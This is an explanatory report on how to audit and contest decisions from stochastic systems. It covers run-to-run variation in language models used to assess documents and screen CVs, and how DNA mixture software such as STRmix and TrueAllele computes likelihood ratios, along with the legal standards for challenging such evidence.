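# Auditing and contesting decisions made by stochastic AI systems

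## What is a stochastic decision system, and why is it hard to check?

A stochastic system can give different outputs for the same input, either because its designers built chance into it or because of how its operators run it. Some of these systems make decisions about people, and others supply evidence that a person uses to decide. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software, which weighs possible explanations of a sample containing DNA from several people. Employers and agencies use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to screen applicants, score documents and compare files with rules. Auditing such a system means testing whether it does its job. People who contest a decision, usually those affected by it, argue that the answer was wrong or that nobody should have relied on it. Both tasks are harder when running the system again may give a different answer.

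Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent a commercial language model the same request five times in one day and got three different answers. The request contained a file of public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement from US Food and Drug Administration guidance, that the study should include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. One run returned "Satisfied" and quoted a precision study that used ten meters. The next returned "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, which used five meters with two replicates each. The other three runs returned "Cannot determine". The model had only these three labels to choose from. Suzuki intends such output as a draft for an expert to check, but the expert would see only one run.

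Other products had the same problem. Suzuki put 70 requests to each of fourteen commercial services, asking for the least random settings each would accept, and twelve of them changed at least one label over two days. Decisions about people show similar instability. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times with each of four models. With GPT-6 Luna, 5.6% of the "fit" or "not fit" labels differed from the label that the same CV usually received. The shortlists changed far more. On average, about 30% of the candidates in the top five by mean score fell out of the top five in a single run. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 1.7% and 18%. A candidate's place on a shortlist depends on everyone else's score as well as their own, and these models often produced ties at the cut-off, so a small change in the scores was enough to swap one candidate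 for another.

### Four sources of difference

A system can give two answers to the same file for quite different reasons, and someone contesting the decision will not know what to ask for without knowing which reason applies.

One source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw the less probable ones. DNA software such as STRmix takes a long, guided random walk through possible explanations of the sample. Both get their randomness from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it is given the same starting number, called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the output therefore looks random from outside but is fully determined by the model, the input, the settings,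 the numerical environment and the state of the generator. Anyone who records all of these can remove this source of variation.

Numerical effects of the hardware and the server are harder to eliminate, because setting a seed does not affect them. A computer rounds after each step of arithmetic, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and a busy server may change that order depending on which other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Suzuki isolated the effect of other requests by running a publicly downloadable model on the company's own server. With the server set so that neighbouring requests could not affect the result, all 350 outputs were identical. With only that setting turned off, the output varied on 58 of 70 requests and the label on five. In a related test,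 switching to a different type of graphics processor, with the same software and settings, changed 34 of 776 labels.

Sometimes the system itself has changed, through a new version or setting, and the user may not know. In Suzuki's test, one Google model gave each request the same label in all five runs on a given day, but the label for one or two requests changed on the second day, although the model name stayed the same. Suzuki, who like any customer could only test the model from outside, could not establish the cause. If a system looks things up, its database or the documents it retrieves may also have changed between runs, in which case, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the second run does not repeat the first.

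The remaining differences come from the human operator. Before running DNA software, an analyst decides how many people contributed to the sample, how strong a signal must be to count, and which two explanations the program should compare. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists these decisions separately from those inside the software, such as the number of steps in the random walk. The program produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the named person contributed, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. According to the review, experts with different assumptions and models often arrive at different ratios, and how much they disagree in a given case is typically unknown. With a language model, the operator's equivalent choices are the wording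 of the instructions, the documents attached and the pass mark.

Run-to-run variation is the difference between outputs when the same system processes the same input again. Only sampling and numerical effects cause it. Outputs can also differ because the system was updated or an analyst changed an assumption, but then the system or the input is no longer the same. Without records, a person who receives two conflicting results cannot tell which of these causes is responsible.

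### Repeatable, reproducible, accurate

Repeatability is agreement between runs under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement between runs made by other people, laboratories or machines. Accuracy is how close the outputs are to the truth. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) asked for measurements of all three in its 2016 report on forensic science. It used "reliability" for the three together, but noted that statisticians often use the word for consistency alone. In a dispute, a vendor can therefore truthfully call a consistent system reliable, and a judge may take that to mean its answers are right.

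An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose an applicant for a benefit deserves a score of 60 and the pass mark is 55. Two systems each score the application five times.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 of 5 |
| System B | 48 | 66 | 57 | 71 | 58 | 60 | 1 of 5 |

System A is perfectly repeatable but refuses a deserving applicant every time. System B is right on average but refuses that applicant in one of the five runs. The average squared error is the square of the constant error (the bias) plus the spread around the average (the variance). This is 10² + 0 = 100 for A and 0 + 62.8 = 62.8 for B. If the runs are independent, averaging five of B's scores would cut its expected squared error to about 12.6, while averaging any number of A's scores would leave its error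 at 100.

B's fault is also easier to detect, because someone who submits the case a few times will notice that something is wrong. Rerunning never exposes A's fault, which can be detected only with a case whose true answer someone already knows.

Laya, one of the models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, is a real system of type A. It returned identical scores in all seven runs, but on a separate set of CVs with known labels, it was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones, scoring 0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more accurate system can also repeat its errors. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that a model called Luna Decisions had 89.08% accuracy in each of three runs and gave the same answers every time, so it missed the same questions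 every time. Another model, JEV, stayed between 87.98% and 88.30% accuracy, but its chosen answer changed on 24 of 1,273 questions, so stable average accuracy does not guarantee that any one person would get the same answer each time.

A system that gives the same answer in several reruns may still change its answer in later ones. If each run has a probability *p* of changing the answer, the chance of seeing no change in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suzuki notes that five unchanged runs rule out only a *p* above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The same formula applies to tests of accuracy. PCAST warned that a method with no errors in 100 independent tests could still have an error rate of 3%.

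Validation tests whether a system does what its users need, using cases whose true answer the testers know. Verification checks that programmers built the software to its written specification. System A could pass verification even if the specification contains the wrong formula. Validation is limited for DNA mixtures because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare with. Laboratories can make samples from known people and check whether the ratio supports the correct conclusion, and whether ratios of a given size are about right as a group. But Butler and colleagues state that nobody can determine the accuracy of the ratio reported in a particular case.

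### Three demands

A person who wants to challenge an output can ask the operator to show that the method works, that this output can be obtained again, and how it was made. Operators often answer one of these requests as if that answered all three.

Evidence that the method works comes from validation, which measures performance across groups of cases. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) imagine a DNA program that is right on 99% of mixtures and always wrong on the remaining 1%. Its validation record would be excellent even though it fails every defendant whose sample is in that 1%. They conclude that the defence should be able to choose test cases resembling its own. If the system is stochastic, a good average over many cases also doesn't show whether a particular output came from a typical run or an outlier.

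Run-to-run variation most directly threatens the demand to obtain the same output again. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government systems that followed a workshop of officials, companies and advocates, makes it a condition of any challenge that the same inputs produce the same outputs when the challenge comes. This is a sensible minimum, but System A meets it easily, and a successful replay can mislead. Suppose that System B's operator stored the seed of run 1. Replaying that run will always return 48, which proves that the record is genuine but does not show that the other four runs passed the applicant. A challenger needs both a replay with the old seed and fresh runs with new ones. Landau and colleagues do not claim that replay is enough, and say that no single practice can make a system contestable.

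To see how an output was made, a challenger needs the inputs, the settings, the operator's choices and perhaps the source code. These can reveal a wrong date of birth or a doubtful assumption about the number of people in a DNA sample, neither of which would show up in a validation study or a replay. They do not show how often the system errs. Abebe and colleagues argue that reading code can uncover programming mistakes but reveals little about error rates unless someone also runs the program. Even a complete file does not guarantee that the system can be rerun. Suzuki points out that providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, while manufacturers must keep medical device documentation for at least ten years.

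### The law behind the demands

In American courts, disputes over whether a method works are mostly disputes about admissibility, that is, whether the judge lets the jury hear the evidence. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test in federal courts with an inquiry into reliability. The judge considers whether the method has been tested and has passed peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists. PCAST reported in 2016 that more than half of the states had rules that track the federal ones and that the rest kept *Frye* or a variant. Neither test expressly covers whether a second run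 would agree with the first, though a judge could consider that under error rates or standards. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a proposed federal Rule 707 would on paper apply the *Daubert* standard to machine-generated evidence. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held the proposal back for revision.

Outside the courtroom, the main constitutional protection is due process, which binds government bodies but not private firms. Its core requirement is that an agency tell people what it is deciding and let them respond at a meaningful time and in a meaningful way. To determine how much procedure is required, a court applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the likely value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the government. Variation between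 runs of an AI system bears on the risk of error, and running the system a few more times may be among the least burdensome safeguards an agency could offer.

When someone asks to see how an output was made, the response is often a claim of trade secrecy, which legally protects information whose value depends on competitors not having it. Courts can compromise by issuing a protective order, which lets the other side see confidential material but restricts, for example, who may read it and how they may use it. For systems that governments buy, Landau and colleagues would go further and bar contractors from using trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge. They concede that a program's inner logic may not help the challenger, but they do not want a trade secrecy claim to prevent the challenger from finding out.

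Software for analyzing DNA mixtures is the main precedent for auditing and contesting these systems because the leading programs search at random, their owners treat the code as commercial property, and lawyers have fought over them for more than fifteen years. STRmix, one of these programs, has been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide, according to a count by its creator that Abebe and colleagues cite. They also found that the chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele, a rival program, co-authored seven of its eight listed validation studies.

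## How does DNA mixture software compute its answer?

STRmix and TrueAllele analyze a chart of peaks that a laboratory produces from the DNA sample. The software searches for combinations of people's DNA that could have produced the chart. Chance plays a part in both the laboratory work and the search. Copying a few molecules of DNA produces somewhat different peaks each time, so repeating the laboratory test gives the software a new input. Run-to-run variation, meaning differences between results when the software analyzes the same chart again, comes only from the search.

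### Peaks, and what confuses them

A forensic test examines about two dozen places in the human genome, each called a locus. At each locus, a short stretch of DNA repeats a number of times that varies between people. Each variant is called an allele and is labelled by its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, and the pair, such as 10,12, is that person's genotype at the locus. The laboratory makes millions of copies of the alleles, sorts them by length and measures how brightly the dye attached to them glows. On the resulting chart, a peak's position shows which allele is present and its height shows roughly how much of that allele there is.

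Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, give an easy example from the Penta E locus. The peaks for alleles 7 and 14 are about 600 units high, and those for alleles 10 and 12 are about 300. The obvious explanation is that a person with genotype 7,14 left twice as much DNA as a person with genotype 10,12.

Small samples are rarely this easy to read. An allele may leave no visible peak because the laboratory started with too few copies of it (drop-out), or an allele that none of the contributors carries may appear (drop-in). Copying errors also produce stutter, a smaller peak that is usually one repeat shorter or longer than the real allele. Butler and colleagues warn that stutter can look exactly like an allele from someone who left very little DNA. A low peak at 13 beside a tall one at 14 might be stutter, a second person's allele, or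 both.

Each extra contributor makes this harder because people share alleles. Three people carry six alleles at a locus, but the chart may show only three or four peaks, some with heights that combine two people's DNA.

### Why hand methods fail

In the usual American hand method, the combined probability of inclusion, the analyst lists every peak above a threshold as an allele, without recording its height, and ignores everything below the threshold. If the suspect's alleles are all on the list, the analyst calculates what share of the population would also fit. In the Penta E example, the four peaks allow ten genotypes, and about a quarter of the population has one of them, so the method gives a statistic of about 4. TrueAllele, which uses the heights, gave 37. A stricter version of the hand method gave no statistic, because the two 300-unit peaks fell below its second threshold of 320.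 Programs that ignore heights lose the same information. *A crime case involving a mixture of three individuals* reports a ratio of about 5 million from EuroForMix, which uses heights, roughly 27 times the ratio from relMix, which ignores them.

The hand method's loss of information usually just weakens the evidence. Its assumption that every contributor's alleles are all visible is a worse problem, because in a low-level mixture of three or more people it is often false, and nobody can tell by eye which alleles are missing. Early software made the same assumption. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021), whose authors include developers of STRmix and EuroForMix, recounts that the police laboratory in Melbourne discovered around 2009 that it had been using such software on samples with missing alleles, known as drop-out. When the laboratory redid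 the work, one result fell from 550 billion to 3, and the police chief barred all DNA evidence from court. STRmix grew out of the reforms that followed.

The newer programs often produce far larger numbers. Across the 72 Virginia cases that Perlin and colleagues studied, TrueAllele averaged 113 billion, compared with 6.68 million for the hand method and 140 for the stricter version of the hand method. But nobody knew for certain who had contributed DNA in these real cases, so the larger numbers do not show that TrueAllele was right more often.

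### The random walk

The analyst tells the program the number of contributors, the threshold for counting a peak, and whether to assume that the mixture contains DNA from a particular person, such as the victim. The laboratory has already used samples that each came from one known person to estimate how much peak heights vary and how much stutter to expect.

Analysts often have to judge how many people contributed to a sample. A common rule is to take the locus with the most alleles, halve the count and round up, so five alleles mean at least three people. This estimate can be too low when contributors share alleles. In one exercise that Gill and colleagues describe, nine of 173 responses for the same sample wrongly excluded a true contributor because the analyst had assumed one person too few. Newer versions of STRmix accept a range, such as three or four people.

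STRmix then starts from randomly chosen genotypes and repeats the following steps, as Gill and colleagues set them out:

1. Pick a locus at random and propose a new set of genotypes there, one for each contributor.
2. Change the other quantities by small random amounts, including how much DNA each person left and how degraded it is.
3. Calculate the peaks that this proposal would produce, including stutter.
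4. Calculate how probable the observed peaks would be if the proposal were true.
5. Accept the proposal as the new current explanation, or reject it and keep the old one.

An example from Perlin and Sinelnikov (2009), in *An Information Gap in DNA Evidence Interpretation*, shows how the comparison with the observed peaks works. The chart had peaks at alleles 12, 13 and 14, with a combined height of 1,062 units. A victim with genotype 13,14 had contributed 70% of the DNA. Allele 12 must therefore have come from the other person, who could have had any of three genotypes. Each of them predicts different heights:

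| Proposed genotype | Peak at 12 | Peak at 13 | Peak at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,12 | 319 | 372 | 372 |
| 12,13 | 159 | 531 | 372 |
| 12,14 | 159 | 372 | 531 |

The observed peak heights rose steadily from allele 12 to allele 14, which fits only the last row. A hand method that ignored the heights would treat all three genotypes as equally likely.

In its basic form, the program always accepts a proposal that explains the peaks better than the current one, and sometimes accepts a worse one, which makes the search a random walk rather than a direct search for the best fit. If a proposal makes the observed peaks half as probable, the program has a 50% chance of accepting it. Over a long walk, the program spends most of its time on good explanations but still visits weaker ones, in proportion to how well they fit.

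The program discards the first part of the walk because the starting point was arbitrary. *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (Riman, Iyer and Vallone, 2021) used the recommended settings for STRmix, which run eight separate walks. Each walk discards the first 100,000 accepted proposals and keeps the next 50,000. The weight of a set of genotypes is the share of the remaining steps that the program spent on that set. A finite walk only estimates the ideal weight, so changing the seed will usually change the result slightly.

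### From weights to a likelihood ratio

The two explanations that the likelihood ratio (LR) compares are H₁, that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H₂, that an unknown person did instead. If *O* stands for the observed peaks, *S*ⱼ for each possible set of genotypes and *w*ⱼ for its weight, then

LR = Pr(*O* | H₁) / Pr(*O* | H₂) = Σ *w*ⱼ Pr(*S*ⱼ | H₁) / Σ *w*ⱼ Pr(*S*ⱼ | H₂)

The vertical bar means "if", and Σ means adding up over all the sets of genotypes. The top and the bottom use the same weights but differ in how probable each set is before anyone looks at the peaks.

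This invented example has one locus and two contributors, one of them a victim whose genotype is known. Suppose that the walk gave weight to only two genotypes for the other contributor and that the suspect has the first. Suppose also that the unknown person in H₂ is unrelated to the suspect, and that the population frequencies are exact and need no correction for shared ancestry.

| Genotype of the other person | Weight | Population frequency | Weight × frequency |
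|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| The alternative | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

If the suspect contributed, the other person certainly has the first genotype, so the top of the fraction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If an unknown person contributed, the bottom is 0.012 + 0.020 = 0.032. The LR is 0.6 / 0.032 = 18.75, so the peaks are 18.75 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if an unknown person did.

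Now suppose a second run spends equal time on the two genotypes. The LR becomes 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 14.3, although the sample and the suspect are the same. If the suspect's genotype had all the weight, the LR would reach its maximum of 1 / 0.02 = 50. *A clustering algorithm for the single cell analysis of mixtures* (2025) cites a general proof that, for comparisons like this one, the LR cannot exceed one divided by the probability that a random person would match.

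TrueAllele also uses a random walk, but it includes the population frequencies when it calculates each genotype's probability. It then divides the probability of the suspect's genotype by that genotype's frequency. In the invented example, the first genotype has a probability of 0.012 / 0.032 = 37.5%, and 37.5% divided by 2% is again 18.75. In the Penta E example, TrueAllele gave genotype 10,12 a probability of 98%. Dividing that by the genotype's frequency of 2.7% gives the published ratio of 37, allowing for rounding.

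The programs multiply the ratios from the separate loci to get a ratio for the whole profile, assuming that the loci are independent. Three loci with an LR of 18.75 each give about 6,600, and twenty give about 3 × 10²⁵. Multiplication is how DNA ratios reach the trillions, but it can also compound small differences. If the LR at all twenty loci fell from 18.75 to 14.3, the total would fall by a factor of about 230. In practice, some ratios would probably go up while others went down, so the differences would partly cancel.

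STRmix can also calculate a range around its answer to account for uncertainty in the population frequencies and for the randomness of the walk. Most laboratories prefer to report the lower end of this range, according to Gill and colleagues, so the number presented in court is often deliberately conservative.

### A zero at one locus

If the walk never visits the suspect's genotype at some locus, that genotype gets a weight of zero, which makes the LR for that locus zero. The programs multiply the LRs for the loci together, so the LR for the whole profile is then zero too, however strongly the other loci point to the suspect. Sometimes this is correct, because the suspect's alleles are missing from the sample. But the walk may also have been too short to reach the true genotype, if that genotype was an unlikely one.

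This happened to Riman and colleagues with two laboratory-made mixtures, where STRmix gave an LR of zero for people whose DNA was known to be present. Susik and Sbalzarini (2023), in *Analysis of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo genotyping algorithm on PROVEDIt mixtures*, traced each zero to a single locus, while every other locus supported inclusion. When Riman and colleagues made the walks ten times longer, the ratios rose to about 10²⁵ and 5 × 10⁹.

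An analyst who checks each locus should notice such a result, and can then leave out the locus or run the program for longer. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* left out such loci for research purposes in a study of real casework. STRmix returned zero in 17% of the two-person cases and 9% of the three-person ones, sometimes because alleles were missing and sometimes because the walk had failed. Leaving out a locus can greatly exaggerate the evidence. For the second of the laboratory mixtures, it would have given a ratio of more than 10²³, over ten trillion times the figure from the longer walk. Running the program for longer is safer because it keeps the evidence against the suspect being a contributor.

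STRmix's developers have argued that a program that accepts such unlikely genotypes would also include more innocent people. Susik, who works for a company developing a rival method, and Sbalzarini tested this with a program that uses a similar model but chooses its steps more efficiently. Its results strongly supported both true contributors, and it did not falsely include more people than STRmix. At least in these two cases, the failure seems to have come from the search rather than a necessary trade-off.

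### A program meant to give one answer

EuroForMix, a free program, has a maximum-likelihood mode that doesn't use a random walk. In this mode, the program looks for the set of values, such as the proportion of DNA from each person and the variability of the peaks, that makes the observed chart most probable. It does this once assuming that the suspect contributed and once assuming that an unknown person did instead, then divides the first maximum probability by the second. For each set of values it tries, it adds up the contributions of all possible genotypes instead of sampling them at random.

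The answer should therefore be the same every time. Susik and Sbalzarini point out that it may still vary if the program sometimes stops at a lower peak instead of the true maximum. EuroForMix also has a mode that uses a random walk, so someone contesting a result needs to know which program and mode the laboratory used.

EuroForMix takes longer to produce its fixed answer because it must repeat its search for each suspect, while STRmix can reuse one set of weights for any number of them. Susik and Sbalzarini found that a single EuroForMix comparison on a four-person mixture regularly took more than an hour. A fixed answer is also not necessarily more accurate. In their 749 comparisons of two- or three-person mixtures with people who had not contributed to them, EuroForMix gave an LR above 1 in 70 cases and STRmix in three, although most of those 70 ratios were below 10. The programs also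 model peak heights differently, which is another reason their answers differ.

### Reading the number correctly

The odds that the suspect contributed, after the DNA result, are the odds based on the other evidence multiplied by the LR. If the other evidence made it an even bet that the suspect contributed, an LR of 18.75 raises the probability to about 95%. If the suspect was one of 1,001 equally plausible people, the same LR raises it to less than 2%. Treating an LR of 18.75 as odds of 18.75 to 1 that the suspect contributed ignores the other evidence, a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

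Small changes in wording can hide the difference. In the federal appeals case *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), TrueAllele had compared the defendant's DNA with a mixture from a gun and produced an LR of 11.5 trillion. The court correctly wrote that the mixture was that many times more likely if the defendant had contributed than if another Caucasian had. But the government's expert called a match "11.5 trillion times more probable than a coincidental match", which listeners could easily mistake for the odds against coincidence. That mistake could decide a case if the LR were in the hundreds, but it would hardly change the conclusion with a number this large, provided that the sample and the model were sound.

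The ratio also depends on who the alternative contributor is. In an example from Butler and colleagues with only two loci, the ratio was 1,144 when the alternative was an unrelated person and 8 when it was the suspect's brother. Gill and colleagues simulated 100 siblings of a person whose DNA was in a mixture. Two of the siblings got ratios of about a million, although neither had contributed. Both ratios fell below 1 when the researchers changed the alternative from an unknown person to a sibling. A defendant whose brother could have been at the scene should therefore ask for a ratio with the brother as the alternative.

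Even a correct LR cannot show how or when the DNA got there. People leave DNA on things they touch, and it can then move between people and objects. Butler and colleagues note that a large blood stain and a swab from a light switch could produce very similar ratios, though they may mean very different things in a case. In *Anderson*, the police found the gun in a bag with the defendant's ID. The LR was strong evidence that his DNA was on the gun, but it could not show whether he left it by handling the gun or it rubbed off his belongings.

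## How much do repeated DNA software runs differ?

Two runs of a DNA program on the same chart usually give likelihood ratios (LRs) within a factor of two or three of each other. Very occasionally, a run gives zero for a person whose LR on a longer run has 25 digits. The analyst's assumptions and the choice of program often affect the LR more than the random seed does. Researchers measure these differences in bans. One ban is a factor of ten, two bans are a factor of 100, and 0.3 of a ban is a factor of two.

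### Ordinary variation

Perlin and colleagues compared duplicate TrueAllele runs on 101 matches from the Virginia cases. The standard deviation was 0.305 ban, or a factor of about two. This measures how far a single run typically falls from the average, and two runs can differ by more because they can fall on opposite sides of it. If the scatter follows a bell curve, 95% of pairs would agree to within a factor of about seven. The standard deviation may also understate the program's variability, because the study defined a match as a reproducible positive result, which excluded comparisons that gave erratic answers.

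*Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* reports two runs of another program on 72 mixtures. For true contributors, the larger LR was no more than twice the smaller one in 94.4% of the mixtures, and the widest gap was a factor of 3.4, between 983 million and 3.33 billion. For non-contributors, the gap reached a factor of 10.7, but both LRs were below 10⁻¹⁶, which is overwhelming evidence of exclusion.

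These differences come from the seed, and the computer seems to add nothing. In *A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the FBI and ESR (the New Zealand institute where several of STRmix's developers work) ran the same files with the same software version and settings, changing only the seeds and the computers. The change of computer did not contribute to the variation in the LRs. In this respect, DNA software is easier to check than the language model in Suzuki's test, which changed some of its labels when it ran on a different graphics processor.

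In the most systematic test of repeated runs, Susik and Sbalzarini picked 23 mixtures at random and ran 144 comparisons ten times each. They used their own Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) program, which they designed to vary less and which chooses its steps more efficiently than an ordinary random walk. For true contributors, the highest and lowest LRs always differed by less than half a ban, a factor of about three, and the standard deviation was below 0.1 ban. Susik and Sbalzarini (2022) had earlier reported that strict rules for when to stop the walk reduced run-to-run variation about tenfold. Much of the variation in older programs therefore seems to result from shorter runs. The HMC program was still consistently wrong about one true contributor to a four-person mixture, whose LR was between 0.12 and 0.23 in every run and so favoured exclusion.

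Some validation studies repeat their runs. Adamowicz, Rambo and Clarke (2022), in *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, ran every calculation five times. But *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* describes a single computation as standard practice in casework, so a court will normally see one result and no measure of how much another run would have differed.

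### C02 and H06

Riman and colleagues made 308 comparisons between two-person mixtures and their true contributors. In two of these, involving the laboratory-made mixtures C02 and H06, STRmix excluded a true contributor because it calculated a likelihood ratio of zero at one locus (D1S1656 in C02 and D3S1358 in H06). The excluded person had supplied about a fifth of the DNA in each mixture. Using the same charts, EuroForMix gave likelihood ratios of 4 × 10²⁷ for C02 and 10¹⁹ for H06.

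With walks ten times longer, STRmix gave about 6 × 10²⁴ for C02 and 4 × 10¹⁹ for H06. Susik and Sbalzarini quote the second figure as about 5 × 10⁹, which appears to be a copying error, since their own program gave 10²⁰ and EuroForMix's result was similar. Leaving out the troublesome locus in H06 would exaggerate the evidence by a factor of about 6,500 using the original figure, or 56 trillion using the quoted one.

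STRmix's walks missed the true contributor's genotype at these loci because that genotype fitted the peaks poorly. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™* (Buckleton, Susik and colleagues, 2023), written by STRmix's developers and others, attributes one of the failures to a mutation where copying of the DNA begins and the other to very poor copying. Either can make a real allele's peak much lower than the model expects.

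A rough calculation shows how the walks can miss such a genotype. Suppose the genotype should get two of every million steps. The standard settings keep 400,000 steps across eight walks, so the program would visit it 0.8 times on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of never visiting it would be e^(−0.8), or 45%. With ten times as many steps, the chance would fall to e^(−8), or about 0.03%. The real risk is higher because each step starts from the last one, and a walk tends to stay near explanations it has already visited.

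Riman and colleagues list a new seed among the usual remedies, along with more steps or larger steps. Two laboratories using the same chart and settings could therefore get different results, one reporting an exclusion and the other an LR in the septillions. The locus should lower the LR. In the HMC program's results, it reduced the overall LR by a factor of about 230 in C02 and about 24,000 in H06, but the other loci easily outweighed this. Buckleton and colleagues add that a longer walk is still not the right way to handle the mutation, because the model does not account for it.

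An average precision figure doesn't show failures like these. Zero has no logarithm, so nobody can express the difference between zero and 10²⁵ in bans, and researchers leave such results out of their precision statistics. Even if included, two failures in 308 comparisons would hardly change the typical figure. A laboratory can therefore truthfully testify that repeated runs of its software usually agree to within a factor of two, even though the run before the court may be one of the failures.

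### Checks for a failed run

STRmix's report includes several diagnostics. One is the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which tests whether the separate walks have settled on the same answer, a state called convergence. If *V* is the variance of the walks' averages and *W* is the average variance within a walk, the statistic for long walks is approximately

√(1 + *V*/*W*)

Walks that agree give a value near 1. STRmix's developers suggest treating a value above 1.2, where *V* is more than 44% of *W*, as a warning. Riman and colleagues found values that high in six of the 53 comparisons where STRmix and EuroForMix differed at least a thousandfold. Longer runs lowered the statistic in all six but raised the LR by at most a factor of ten.

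The statistic can also look excellent when there has been a serious failure, because eight walks that all miss the same genotype still agree with one another. Susik and Sbalzarini point out that if only one walk finds the suspect's genotype, the program reports a positive LR, although each of the other seven would have given zero on its own. An analyst would have to look at the walks separately to notice this.

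For C02 and H06, the most useful check was also the simplest, the list of LRs by locus, where the single zero stood out. For a mixture labelled E04, the average fit between the model and the peaks helped. STRmix gave a true contributor an LR of 0.05, and the fit had a warning value. Riman and colleagues found that two peaks labelled as alleles in the laboratory's data were false. Removing them raised the LR to about 6, which changed weak evidence against inclusion into weak evidence for it. They had time to inspect only the cases where the two programs' results differed greatly, but they say that a laboratory should check every case. A laboratory with only one program can't use such differences to find problem cases.

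### The analyst's choices

*STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (Bright, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on how run-to-run variation compares with other causes of variation. The researchers sent two laboratory-made mixtures to 174 participants in 42 laboratories and fixed the population data and most of the program's settings. One mixture contained plenty of DNA. Apart from one participant who ignored a locus and one who used an unusual method for false peaks, everyone who analyzed it got an LR of about 10²⁹, with a total spread of 0.2 ban, whether they assumed three contributors or four.

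The other mixture had about a seventh as much DNA, from four people. Most participants correctly assumed four contributors, but their LRs still fell into groups, because laboratories had different settings in the software that turns the raw signal into peaks:

| Peak-detection settings | Peaks found | LR for the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Light smoothing, wide baseline window | 82 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
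| Light smoothing, narrow baseline window | 82 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| No smoothing, wide baseline window | 85 | 200,000 to 1.3 million |
| Light smoothing, wide window, heights rescaled | 86 to 88 | 500,000 to 4 million |

Results within each row differ by at most about a factor of eight, which includes variation from the random walk. Results in different rows can differ by up to a factor of 200. That gap comes from settings in a program that runs before STRmix, and a lawyer might never think to ask about them.

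The number of contributors mattered most. Analysts assumed three contributors in eleven submissions, and nine of these are the false exclusions that Gill and colleagues describe. In the other two, the analysts left out the locus that caused the conflict and reported a positive LR, without explaining why. The number of contributors was hard to choose because the locus had seven peaks, which an analyst could explain by four contributors or by three and a stray allele.

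Bright and colleagues, who include STRmix's developers, rank the random walk as the smallest cause of difference. They conclude that results departing from the usual one almost always differed only slightly or were "conservative", meaning they favoured the defendant. But both suspects in the exercise had contributed DNA, so it could not show how these choices affect an innocent person's LR. A false exclusion also does not favour a defendant who says the excluded person committed the crime.

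Gill and colleagues describe a harder exercise in which laboratories using the program LRmix produced LRs from 2,600 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for the same mixture. They attribute the spread mainly to human decisions, such as the analyst's estimate of the probability that an allele had gone missing. Bright and colleagues object that the organizers designed the mixture to be difficult and altered the chart with image-editing software, and that only 44% of the laboratories said their method met international validation requirements. The range is therefore a poor guide to ordinary casework, but it shows how much the analyst's decisions can matter.

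Even a technical choice that few people would dispute can change the LR more than the seed does. When Susik and Sbalzarini changed how their program estimates the frequency of rare alleles, the LR typically shifted by 0.22 ban for a suspect with one such allele and 0.44 ban for a suspect with two.

### Two programs, one chart

Riman and colleagues found no significant difference between STRmix and EuroForMix in how well they separated contributors from non-contributors overall, but the programs often disagreed in individual cases. Their likelihood ratios differed at least a thousandfold for 53 of the 1,257 true contributors, usually ones who had left little DNA. For one badly degraded sample, STRmix gave a ratio of about 4,000 and EuroForMix gave 200 billion.

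Some of these gaps came from how the researchers had prepared the data. The version of EuroForMix they used could not model one common type of stutter, so it treated some stutter peaks as alleles. Deleting one such peak from a chart raised its LR from about 10²² to 10²⁶. But programs can give different LRs even when their models are nearly the same. For one true contributor to a four-person mixture, Susik and Sbalzarini's HMC program gave an LR of 0.8 and STRmix gave 3.2 million.

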